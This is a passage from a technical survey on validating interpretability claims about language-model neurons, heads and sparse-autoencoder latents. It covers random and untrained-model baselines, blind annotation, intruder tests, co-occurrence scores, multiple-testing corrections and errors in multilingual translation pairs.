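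Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the 30 sources and 150 targets for each head and asked it to describe any pattern. It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Five graduate students then judged a random sample of 272 heads. They counted a pattern only if it covered at least 20 of the 30 sources and involved the targets, so a list of countries with unrelated targets didn't qualify.

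GPT-4o agreed with the students about whether there was a pattern for 80% of the heads. In 87% of its errors, or about one in six of all heads, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. It described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the students saw one. GPT-4o is therefore probably right when it reports no pattern, but its descriptions need checking. The students didn't judge lists from random matrices, so we don't know how often they would see a pattern in such lists.

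### Relation-specific neurons

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the words it connects. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and 12 relations with more than 300 facts each, such as a company and its CEO, or a star and its constellation. They set aside 50 facts per relation for testing and used the rest to find neurons, in four steps:

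1. Turn each fact into a prompt, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and discard the prompts that the model gets wrong.
2. For each relation, add four times as many prompts about other relations.
3. Average each neuron's output over all the tokens of a prompt, and rank the prompts by this average.
4. Keep the 3,000 neurons whose rankings best separate the relation's prompts from the others.

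Average precision measures the separation. It is 1 if all the relation's prompts rank above all the others, and about 0.2 for a neuron that ranks the prompts at random, since a fifth of them belong to the relation. A neuron that becomes strongly negative for the relation ranks the relation's prompts last, so this measure would miss it.

Liu and colleagues define "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting each output of three matrices in each feed-forward layer as a neuron. One matrix contains the gate vectors and another contains the in vectors, so one gated neuron counts twice. The third produces the layer's output, whose coordinates combine contributions from many neurons. By this count, the 7B model has 835,584 neurons, and 3,000 of them is about 0.4%.

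Setting the 3,000 neurons to zero clearly reduced accuracy on the held-out facts for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero changed it little. Accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the landmark-to-country relation in the 13B model.

The number of neurons that must be set to zero to reduce accuracy varies a great deal between relations. In the 7B model, setting 50 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were set to zero. The researchers suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

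The neurons also seem to work together. Liu and colleagues took 103 questions that the 7B model still answered correctly after they removed the top 1,000 neurons, but got wrong after they removed the top 3,000. If the additional 2,000 neurons were responsible, removing only those should have caused the same errors, but it did so for just 25 of the questions. The paper's later abstract concludes that no single neuron fully encodes a fact.

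The experiment leaves it less clear what these neurons respond to. Liu and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy must be due to the relation, because the held-out facts share no subjects with the facts used to find the neurons. But the two sets do share a type of subject and the same phrasing. Every prompt about CEOs mentions a company, while most of the other prompts mention people, landmarks or stars. The CEO prompts would therefore rank highly for a neuron that detects companies, and removing that neuron could hurt answers about companies that weren't used to select it.

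Another relation with the same type of subject can test this explanation. If the neurons for company to CEO detected companies, removing them should also hurt answers about where companies are headquartered. Removing them slightly improved those answers in both models, which is evidence against this explanation for company to CEO. The researchers also found that the neurons often affect answers in other languages, so English wording alone probably doesn't explain them.

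The neurons found for a relation are still not fully separated from those for its type of subject. In the 13B model, the researchers also looked for neurons for 11 types of subject, using prompts such as "Lincoln has a". The neurons for "company" overlapped noticeably with those for the company-to-CEO relation, and the neurons for "landmark" with those for the landmark-to-continent relation, though most neurons belonged only to relation sets or only to subject sets.

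### The same neurons re-examined in 2026

Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) re-examined the procedure in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* and found that the results depend on choices that the 2025 paper had mostly treated as settings. Three of the four researchers had also worked on that earlier paper.

The number of relevant neurons has been found to differ between relations. Selecting 3,000 neurons for every relation therefore includes many irrelevant ones when a relation has far fewer relevant neurons, and leaves out many relevant ones when it has far more. Differences between two relations in such a comparison may reflect how many relevant neurons each has more than how the model handles them.

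The choice of internal signal also affects which neurons turn up, and the 2025 study had already found signs of this. Removing 3,000 neurons chosen using only the in vectors' outputs had little effect on most relations, but removing 3,000 chosen using only the gate vectors' outputs gave results similar to those for all three matrices. Someone who had measured only the in vectors might have concluded that there were no relation-specific neurons.

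Hirlimann and colleagues also looked at overlap between relations. In the 7B model, the sets of neurons for a person's mother and a person's father share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The 2025 paper suggested that the overlap might arise because the facts for these two relations are about many of the same celebrities. The re-examination instead concludes that overlap between relations is structural and not caused by shared subjects.

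Their preliminary results on product to company raise a different problem, which is that the benchmark groups together facts the model may handle separately. This relation covers very different kinds of products. The researchers found no strong set of neurons for it as a whole, possibly because the method missed them, but ablation had a much stronger effect when they tested only cars and their makers.

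*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result by Proietti and Lenci, who looked for a single direction in Llama-2's token vectors that leads from a whole to its part. They found one only for certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) reports that the accuracy of classifiers trained to detect relations from a model's internal states correlates with how specific the relation is and how connected its entities are.

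A low score can mean that the relation is too broad, and splitting it into narrower relations and testing those is reasonable. But anyone who tries enough subsets of the pairs will find one that scores well by chance, so a subset chosen after seeing the results has to be tested on new pairs before its score counts as evidence.

### How one relation passes for another

Two relations can share many pairs. Elhelo and Geva's country-to-language set includes (Denmark, Danish), which is also a country-to-nationality pair. Suppose a set has 40 countries, and the language and nationality have the same name for 25 of them. A component that promotes only nationalities would score 25/40, or 63%, on country to language, far above a 15% threshold.

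The mistake is visible in the other 15 countries, where the component scores 0% for language and 100% for nationality. For Brazil, it promotes "Brazilian" and not "Portuguese", and for Austria it promotes "Austrian" and not "German". A good set of pairs should contain enough cases like these, with their results listed separately, because the mistake is hard to see in the overall score.

Relations can also share sources without sharing targets. With k = 10, a component that promotes anything to do with a country could have "Paris", "French" and "Europe" in its top ten for France. It would pass for capital, language and continent even if all it did was promote associated words. Elhelo and Geva report that heads often implement several relations. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads known for copying names also passed for country to capital, country to language and year to following year. They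 interpret these heads as having several functions. This is plausible for relations as different as copying a name and giving the following year, but a head could pass for both capitals and languages because of one broad association.

Lowering k to 1 helps here too, as does adding associated words as decoys. For France, we could check whether "Paris" ranks above "Lyon", "wine" and "Macron". If the component promotes the decoys just as strongly, its relation is "associated with the country" rather than the narrower "capital".

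In experiments that choose neurons from text, using the same subjects for different relations can create misleading overlap. If the same 200 celebrities appear in the prompts for mother and father, a neuron that responds to some of their names will seem to belong to both relations. Dividing the celebrities between the two relations removes this cause of overlap. However, when two relations have exactly the same subjects, the subject gives no clue to which relation a prompt is about. If a neuron separates "The mother of X is" from "The father of X is" for the same people, the difference can't come from their names.

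### Keeping test words out of training

Researchers can also test for relations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal states. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to classify pairs of English words as synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (a more general word, as in "dog" to "animal"), hyponyms (a more specific word, as in "dog" to "beagle") or unrelated. They studied whole layers rather than single neurons, but their set of pairs is a good template for testing either.

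The set contains 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each relation, plus 1,000 random pairs verified to be unrelated. With the unrelated pairs included, a probe has to detect whether two words are related as well as classify the relation. The set has no duplicates and no overlap between the hypernym and hyponym pairs, and it keeps WordNet's mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

They then put 80% of the pairs in a training set and 20% in a test set, with no lemma appearing in both. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "dog" and "dogs" share a lemma. After the split, they put each pair into three sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". If they had written the sentences first and then split them at random, the same pair could have appeared in both sets with different wording.

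Splitting the data by pair isn't enough, because the same word can still appear in both the training and test sets. If ("dog", "animal") is in the training set and ("cat", "animal") is in the test set, a probe can succeed by remembering that "animal" is usually the general word. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and others in which a probe had to decide whether one word was a hypernym of another. Its accuracy was over 90% on new hypernyms of words it had seen in training, but below 60% when both words were new, where guessing would give about 50%.

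The training pairs can also leak the property being tested. To test whether a model's representation of hypernyms is transitive, one might train a probe on "dog" to "mammal" and "mammal" to "animal", then see whether it accepts "dog" to "animal". Cao and colleagues point out that this shows little if the training set also contains such indirect pairs, because the probe can learn transitivity from them.

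Even with separate lemmas, Diera and Scherp's probes did well on Llama 3.1 8B. At the best layer for each relation, accuracy was 98% for antonyms, 84% for hyponyms, 75% for hypernyms and 74% for synonyms. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%. Accuracy on synonyms was much lower in GPT-2, at 54%.

In the first of two further tests, the researchers reversed the words in each pair, so hypernym pairs became hyponym pairs and vice versa. A probe that detects direction should do equally well on both versions. On Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernym pairs and from 89% to 65% for hyponym pairs. It stayed at 91% for unrelated pairs, whose label doesn't change. The probe had therefore learned something besides direction, which its overall accuracy didn't show. Anyone testing a neuron for the country-to-capital relation can run the same check by also scoring it on capital-to-country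 pairs.

The second test changed the wording of the prompts. Averaged over layers, accuracy fell from 72% with the original sentences to 47% with the unfamiliar sentence "A occurs with B" and 55% with just the two words. At the best layer, accuracy was 84% with the original sentences, 92% with "A occurs with B", and 74% with just the two words. A test of one layer with one prompt could therefore have made the probe seem either robust or fragile.

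Diera and Scherp also intervened on up to 1% of the features that a separate network had found in each model. On Llama, removing the 256 features that mattered most to the probe changed the probe's output from the correct relation to a wrong one for 24% of synonym pairs and 62% of antonym pairs. Removing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. These experiments measured the probe's output, not the words the model produced, so they don't show that the model uses the features to predict text, and the researchers limit their claims accordingly.

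We can split the pairs for relation scores in the same way, using one part to choose the neurons or heads and the other to compute the scores we report. With few pairs, however, those scores are coarse. An 80/20 split of GPT-2's 43 country-capital pairs leaves nine for testing, so each pair changes the score by 11 percentage points. The same split of Diera and Scherp's 1,000 pairs leaves 200, so each changes the score by half a point.

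## Checking whether the words are really related

With a word list, nobody has chosen the relation in advance, so we need to know how often people would find a relation among unrelated words.

### How often a random list shows a pattern

Suppose a category such as animals covers 1% of the vocabulary, and we draw 30 words at random. The probability that exactly j of them are animals is

C(30, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(30−j)

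where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j words out of 30. Adding this up for j = 4 and above gives 0.00022, or about 1 in 4,500. Four animals in a list would therefore be good evidence if we had decided beforehand to look for animals.

But annotators accept any category they recognise. If there are 1,000 categories of this size and we treat them as independent, the probability that at least one has four or more members in the list is 1 − (1 − 0.00022)^1000, or about 0.20. One random list in five would show a "concept", and a model with 10,000 neurons would yield about 2,000 of them even if every list were random. Requiring more words helps a great deal:

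| Words required out of 30 | Probability for one category | Random lists with at least one pattern | Expected among 10,000 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00022 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.000012 | 1.2% | 115 |
| 6 | 0.0000005 | 0.05% | 5 |

With 1,000 categories of 1% each, an average word belongs to ten categories. This is plausible, since "Paris" is a capital, a French place, a first name and a word that starts with P. Overlapping categories tend to pass together, which lowers the 20% somewhat. Larger categories raise it. For example, a single category covering 5% of the vocabulary, as personal names might, has four or more members in 6% of random lists. These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody knows how many categories a reader has in mind.

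The calculation predicts 0.22 patterns per random list, but Geva and colleagues' annotators found about 0.5 per random vector. This may be partly because the top words of a random vector are not random words.

### Random words are too easy a baseline

Related tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so a direction that gives one of them a high score tends to give the others high scores too. Across random directions, the correlation between two tokens' scores equals the cosine between their vectors.

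Suppose "nurse" and "doctor" have equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.6. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token needs a score roughly 3.2 standard deviations above the average to be in the top 30. If a random direction gives "nurse" a score of 3.5, the expected score of "doctor" is 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1, and "doctor" also reaches the top 30 about 8% of the time, compared with 0.06% for an unrelated token. The direction has nothing to do with medicine, but once one medical word is in the top 30, others are over 100 times as likely as unrelated tokens to be there too.

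A neuron's list therefore needs to beat lists from a baseline that keeps the embeddings as they are:

- **Random directions.** The simplest kind are equally likely to point anywhere. A stricter kind has the same covariance as the real vectors, which means that its coordinates vary together in the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use both kinds.
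- **Shuffled weights.** For each coordinate separately, we shuffle its values among the neurons of a layer. This keeps every coordinate's mean and spread but breaks up the combinations that training produced. Shuffling whole output vectors between neurons wouldn't work, because every word list would survive intact under a different neuron's number. That shuffle is useful only for testing word pairs.
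- **Untrained models.** We run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights.

A baseline can also be too strict. If many neurons in a layer represent cities, the layer's covariance will reflect this, and random directions with that covariance may also produce lists of cities. Results for both kinds of random direction are therefore worth reporting.

When we test vocabulary projection against an untrained model, it is better to keep the trained embeddings and randomise all the other weights. If we randomise the embeddings too, related tokens no longer have similar vectors, and we are again comparing against lists of random words.

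### What untrained models produce

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and untrained models in this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied latents rather than neurons. Latents, also called features, are found in a model's activations by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that learns to rebuild those activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time.

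The models were from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each one, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on five versions:

1. The trained model.
2. A version in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings.
3. The same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings left in place.
4. The model as it was before any training.
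5. A control that used the trained model but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared.

They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the latent.

In the smallest Pythia models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions. In the largest, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. So, at least in the larger models, a high average score doesn't show that the descriptions capture anything the model learned.

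The control suggests that the random models did so well because each token still enters the network with the same vector every time. A latent in a random network can therefore fire on "school" and get an accurate description. When the control removes this consistency, the good scores disappear. Heap and colleagues tested how specific the latents were by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is zero for a latent that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, so their latents mostly detected particular tokens.

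A list of a single word, however clean, is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned something than a list of different words that share a meaning. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and used one model to write the descriptions. They claim only that the average scores fail to show autoencoders finding more in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing more there.

### Blind annotators who can answer "no pattern"

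The first check is to have annotators read the neuron lists mixed with baseline lists, without knowing which are which. All the lists should have the same length and format. For each list, the annotators either name the relation and mark the words that fit it, or answer "no pattern". The researchers should decide beforehand how many words a pattern needs, because an annotator who has found three related words will be tempted to decide that three is enough.

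In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) added two safeguards that would work equally well for neurons. They were testing topic models, which are statistical methods for finding groups of words, called topics, in a collection of documents. When they asked people to rate how related the words in each topic were, they included 16 topics deliberately made of unrelated words. Anyone who rated these highly was probably not paying attention. They also asked whether people knew the words, since a list of rare boating terms looks random to someone who has never sailed.

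They calculated that they needed at least 15 people per topic for a 90% chance of detecting the differences between models that interested them. Many studies of neurons use one annotator per list, which may be enough to estimate an average over hundreds of lists but is weak evidence about any particular neuron.

### Agreement between annotators

If two people read the same list and name different relations, at least one of the names is doubtful. The percentage of lists on which they agree can be misleading, though. If each reports a pattern in 80% of lists at random, they will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

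kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 80% of lists, kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. For ratings on a scale, Hoyle and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and found an average correlation of 0.75.

Two annotators may both report a pattern but mean different ones, such as "hospitals" and "public buildings", so comparing the words they marked is a better test than comparing their yes or no answers. Even perfect agreement shows only that the pattern is in the words. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, annotators agreed that there was a pattern as often for random directions as for BERT's coordinates, so researchers also need to measure agreement on baseline lists.

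### The intruder test

Annotators can also test a list without naming anything. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but highly probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked eight people to find the one that didn't belong. The score is the share of people who picked the intruder, and guessing would give one in six.

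Most people quickly pick "apple" as the word that doesn't belong in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", no word stands out, so people choose more or less at random. The intruder has to be probable in another topic because people might otherwise reject it just for being rare.

For a neuron, we can take the intruder from the top of another neuron's list, as long as it scores low for the neuron under test. The intruder should resemble the other words in frequency, capitalisation and part of speech, or people will find it for the wrong reason. We also have to merge spelling variants, because an intruder is easy to spot among five forms of "thank". Chang and colleagues told people to judge meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. Under those instructions, a list of words ending in "ed" would fail, so a test of neurons needs different instructions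 or a separate round for patterns of grammar and spelling.

One topic in the study included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Eight people tried to pick out the intruder, a word from outside the topic. Seven chose "taxis", so at most one was right. The topic scored low even though its other four words clearly belong together. It helps to record which word people chose as well as whether they were right.

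The "taxis" example also shows that people's errors aren't independent. If the eight people had guessed independently, four or more of them would have found the intruder only 3% of the time. But if six words have nothing in common and everyone picks the same odd-looking one, that word will be the intruder one time in six, and the list will then get a perfect score. Adding more people doesn't solve this, so each neuron should be tested with several sets that have different words and different intruders.

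A list can also fail the test even when its words are related. Hoyle and colleagues describe a *New York Times* topic containing the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker". Only 23% of people found the intruder, but the words are typical of property listings. A relation like this is hard to see without the documents it comes from.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts the test to text that activates a latent. A language model is given four passages that activate the latent and one that doesn't but does activate another latent, and has to find the odd one out. The test uses whole passages instead of single words because many latents fire on several tokens in a passage. The paper reports accuracy separately for ten bands of activation strength, which makes it easy to spot a latent that is clear only at its strongest activations.

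### Co-occurrence scores

A cheaper check is to count how often the words in a list appear near each other in a large corpus. The usual measure is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(v, w) = log[P(v, w) ÷ (P(v) × P(w))] ÷ −log P(v, w)

P(v) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain v, and P(v, w) is the share that contain both words. Suppose a corpus has a million such stretches, with "nurse" in 1,000, "hospital" in 2,000, and both in 200. If the words were independent, we would expect to find both in two stretches. They occur together 100 times as often, so their NPMI is log 100 ÷ −log 0.0002, or 0.54. NPMI is 0 for independent words and 1 for words that only ever occur together. The score for a list is the sum or average over all its pairs, and a 30-word list has 435 pairs.

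Topic-model researchers adopted such scores because the scores had agreed fairly well with human judgments of older models. Hoyle and colleagues looked at 40 papers that claimed newer neural models produced better topics, and found that none had run a systematic human evaluation. So they compared one older model with two newer ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, using both NPMI and human judgments.

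One of the newer models clearly scored best on NPMI. It also did better on the intruder test, but when people rated the topics directly, they rated the older model's higher. NPMI's rank correlation with the human scores was between 0.27 and 0.48, except when the researchers computed NPMI on a small held-out sample, where the correlation could be as low as 0.17. In simulated comparisons between pairs of models, between 31% and 48% of the differences that were significant by NPMI had no matching difference in the human scores. The best alternative measure still got about one in five wrong.

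NPMI and human judgments can disagree on individual topics. One topic that began "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr" had an NPMI of 0.56 but a human rating of only 1.6 out of 3. Its words are abbreviations that always appear together in company earnings reports. Another topic, with "city", "mayor", "state" and "governor", had an NPMI of just 0.09, although everyone found its intruder. These words are related but may not often occur within ten words of each other.

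Word lists from neurons raise further difficulties. Spelling variants and synonyms often replace each other in a sentence, so a list of them can score low. A fragment such as "ian" isn't a word, so we can't count its occurrences as one. Language models also learn their embeddings from text, so we expect words with similar embeddings to co-occur more than most. A list from a random direction may therefore also get a good NPMI, and only the difference between neuron and baseline lists is informative. Anyone who reports a score should state the corpus, the length of the stretches and the number of words, but only 10 of the 40 papers clearly named the corpus.

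### Correcting for many tests

A test with a 5% false-positive rate will pass about 500 of 10,000 meaningless lists. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Checking 10,000 lists against 1,000 categories takes 10 million tests, so the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000000005. In the earlier calculation, a list would then need eight of its 30 words to fall in a 1% category, instead of four.

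This correction guards against even one false positive, which is stricter than most studies need. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. To keep this rate to about 5%, we sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests, and accept that result and all those before it.

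*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores 141 latents from a protein model with an intruder test in which guessing gives 20% accuracy. Of these, 61 do better than chance at the uncorrected 5% level. If none of the latents meant anything, we would expect about seven to pass, so up to roughly one in nine of the 61 may be false positives. The paper instead requires at least 50% accuracy. Each latent had at least 24 trials, and guessing would reach 50% in 24 trials less than once in a thousand times.

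Formulas like these assume we know what results to expect by chance, which we don't for word lists. Random directions also produce clusters of related words, so p-values that assume the words were picked at random will be too small. It's safer to make lists from matched random directions and count how many pass the same test. If 5,000 of 10,000 neuron lists pass, and so do 20% of the random lists, then up to 2,000 of the 5,000, or 40%, could be chance patterns. When a paper prints its five best neurons out of 10,000, the fair comparison is with the five best of 10,000 random directions rather than five typical ones.

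### When a language model reads the lists

No one can read hundreds of thousands of lists, so researchers often have a language model name the relation. If the prompt asks what the words have in common, the model will usually give an answer, because the question implies that there is one. It can ignore words that don't fit, complete a fragment so that it does fit, or choose a label as broad as "words used in formal writing". Elhelo and Geva found that most of GPT-4o's mistakes were reports of patterns that people couldn't see. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o mislabeled some of the latents that best predicted the answers in various classification tasks.

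We can measure how often this happens by mixing three kinds of test list with the neuron lists:

- **Random words** that match the neuron lists in frequency and format.
- **Top words of matched random directions.**
- **Lists with a planted relation**, such as six tools among 24 unrelated words.

The language model should get one list at a time, with the same prompt each time, and be allowed to answer "no pattern". It should also name the words it based its label on. Someone who hasn't seen the model's reasoning can then check whether those words fit the label.

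The false-positive rate is the share of random-word lists that get a label. Some of these labels will correctly describe accidental patterns, like the one list in five calculated above, while others will describe relations the words don't have. Checking the named words separates the two. Labels for random directions may also be correct, but they show how often the procedure finds a relation without any neuron behind it. The planted lists show how many real relations the model misses, which matters because a prompt that makes the model too cautious would also lower the false-positive rate.

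If the model labels 40 of 200 random-word lists, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%. With only 20 lists, the interval would be too wide to be much use. The rate applies only to that model and prompt, so changing either means measuring it again.

Some researchers check a label by having a second language model use it to predict which passages activate the neuron or latent. This catches many made-up labels, but Korznikov and colleagues show that the scores also need a baseline. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some of the directions held at or near random values. GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents of each kind, using up to 15 of each latent's most activating passages. Another copy then used each description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would be right half the time.

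Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on average. A version whose output directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88. This version was only partly random, because the directions could move until their cosine with the starting point was 0.8, and the autoencoder could freely learn when each latent should fire. In a stricter version, the directions that determine when a latent fires were random and fixed, much like a neuron with a random input vector. About 30% of those latents still scored above 0.7, so a score of 0.7 for a single neuron's label is not strong evidence that the neuron has learned anything.

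### Independent evidence for word pairs

We can check a word pair by looking for its relation in a source independent of the model. Co-occurrence counts aren't fully independent, since the model learned from the same kind of text. Dictionaries, WordNet and human association norms are more independent, but each covers different relations.

A dictionary or thesaurus is the best evidence for synonyms, opposites and word forms, and a bilingual dictionary is the best for translations. These sources usually won't connect "nurse" with "hospital", because neither word defines the other. They also leave out most names and all tokenizer fragments. Because they list rare senses, they can support a pair that no ordinary reader would recognise.

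WordNet specifies the relation between words and its direction, so you can use it to confirm that "animal" is a more general term than "dog". But its links mostly concern what kind of thing something is or what it is part of, not what tends to go with it. Chang and colleagues compared their intruder scores with the average WordNet similarity of the words in each topic, and the correlation was only 0.11. A low WordNet similarity is therefore poor evidence that people would see no connection. They ignored words that WordNet didn't contain and, for words with several senses, used whichever senses were most similar, so two words can count as similar because of senses that no one had in mind.

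Association norms record the first word that comes to mind when people see a cue word. For example, people often respond to "bank" with "money". *Metaphor Interpretation Using Word Embeddings* (Bar, Dershowitz and Dankin, 2018) describes the University of South Florida norms, which contain responses to 5,019 cues, collected from over 6,000 people since 1973. Norms include many everyday connections that dictionaries omit, but they don't name the relation. The responses to "school" include "teacher", "bus", "homework" and "boring", each related to it in a different way. They also include "USF", the university's initials, presumably because of where the participants were.

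Researchers set a minimum strength to filter out such responses. Swift (2020), in *Word Embeddings Inherently Recover the Conceptual Organization of the Human Mind*, kept only pairs with an association probability above 5%, "to exclude spurious or idiosyncratic associations". He also required a value in both directions and averaged the two. For example, in one set of English norms, people saw "outer" 283 times and answered "space" 49 times, a forward strength of 17%. They saw "space" 296 times and answered "outer" 22 times, a backward strength of 7%. The average is 12%. Swift doesn't specify whether the 5% limit applied to each direction or to the average. After he applied all his conditions, 9,961 pairs remained from the South Florida norms.

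The number of people needed to pass a 5% cutoff depends on how many responded to each cue. The Japanese norms that Swift used have about 50 participants per cue, so a response passes if three people give it. The South Florida norms average 149 per cue, so a response needs eight. *Semantic network analysis of abstract and concrete word associations* (Lakhzoum, Izaute and Ferrand, 2021) instead kept any response that at least two people gave. With about 84 responses per cue, that is a lower threshold of roughly 2.4%.

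Swift also tried stricter limits of 10%, 15% and 20%. He grouped words by their associations and again by their embeddings, and the two groupings agreed more closely as the limit rose, possibly because weak associations are mostly noise. However, agreement also rose when he added weakly associated words to the embedding networks at random, so closer agreement isn't a reliable sign that a limit has removed the right pairs. There seems to be no strong reason to choose 5%, so it is sensible to check whether a conclusion also holds at 2% and 10%.

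A pair's absence from the norms is only weak evidence that the words are unrelated. Lakhzoum and colleagues' French network has 4,758 words but only about 0.05% of the possible links between them. Only 1,100 of the words were cues, so nobody was asked about most of the pairs. Swift required a response in both directions, which also removes one-way associations, and these can be good pairs.

We should therefore sort pairs into "supported", "contradicted" and "not found", and record which source supports each supported pair. Annotators can judge the "not found" pairs mixed with pairs known to be unrelated, without being told which are which. The number of valid pairs also needs a baseline, because some of the 900 pairs from two 30-word lists will be valid by chance. We can get one by pairing the neuron's source words with the target words of other neurons in the same layer. If 40 of the neuron's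 own 900 pairs are valid and the pairings with other neurons average 35, almost all of the 40 could have come from words common throughout the layer.

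## Checking word pairs in multilingual text

To test whether a model component translates English words into Spanish, researchers need translation pairs, which they usually take from a bilingual dictionary or from parallel text, where each sentence is paired with its translation. Programs compile many of these resources from the web, and they make mistakes that a researcher who doesn't know both languages can easily miss. These mistakes can raise or lower the component's score.

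### How bad pairs arise

The "March", Hawaiian and "joke" examples below draw on two audits. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues read samples from five large multilingual text collections for *Quality at a Glance* (2021). Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard checked a widely used set of bilingual dictionaries for *Lost in Evaluation* (2019).

| Cause | Example pair | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
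| Misaligned sentences | English "March" → Portuguese "Novembro" | A program matched "24 March 2018" with "14 Novembro 2018". |
| Copied names and numbers | "Skype" → "Skype" | The string is the same in both languages, so copying it counts as translating it. |
| False friends | English "gift" → German "Gift" | The German word means "poison". |
| Words with several senses | English "spring" → French "ressort" | A "ressort" is a metal spring, so the pair is wrong in a list of seasons. |
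| Shared word fragments | "pens" → "think" | If the tokenizer splits French "penser" (to think) into "pens" and "er", the first token looks like an English word. |
| Mislabelled languages | English "water" → "nsuo", as Hawaiian | "Nsuo" is Twi, a language of Ghana. Much of one collection's Hawaiian text is really Twi. |
| Inflected forms | English "joke" → Bulgarian "шегата" | The word means "the joke". The dictionary lists "шега" (joke) but not this form. |

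The Bulgarian pair shows the opposite mistake from the others, because it is a good pair that an automatic check would reject.

Misaligned sentences are hard to spot because they often look right. Kreutzer and colleagues found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A program that pairs words by their position would extract "UK" → "Nederland", and someone might look for a relation between the two countries. The same sentences yield the correct pair "prime minister" → "minister-president", so the share of misaligned sentences in a corpus isn't the same as the share of wrong word pairs.

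Copying can affect a whole corpus. In JW300, a multilingual collection taken from one website, 48 of the 417 language labels are for sign languages, but the text under these labels is in another language, mostly English or Spanish. The text labelled as English and Zambian sign language is English on both sides, so every translation pair extracted from it would contain the same word twice.

### What the audits found

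Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, who read about 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language or language-pair corpora. One person labelled each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language or not language at all. The three error columns below weight every language equally.

| Collection | Correct, equal weight per language | Correct, weighted by size | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Languages under half correct |
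|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 19 of 20 |
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 44 of 65 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 4 of 21 |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | – | 16% | 11% | 9 of 48 |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | – | 6% | 7% | 11 of 51 |

The first three collections contain parallel text, and the last two contain separate text in each language. Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct line in the sample. The two "correct" columns differ because text in large languages is usually cleaner. Over 63% of the sentences in mC4 are in its eight largest languages, which all had near-perfect quality, so an overall average hides the problems in small languages.

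The volunteers concentrated on the smallest corpora and on languages they could read, so the averages don't describe a typical language. They were also told to forgive minor translation mistakes, so the sampled text is somewhat worse than the table suggests. The collections may have changed since 2021, but the errors are a good reason to read a sample of any corpus before taking pairs from it.

Even people who don't know a language can catch many of the errors. On a subset of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct. Automatic filtering was less successful. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a language-identification model and used it to filter the corpora that were less than half correct. The median share of correct lines rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall, the share of good lines that the filter kept, fell by 77.5%.

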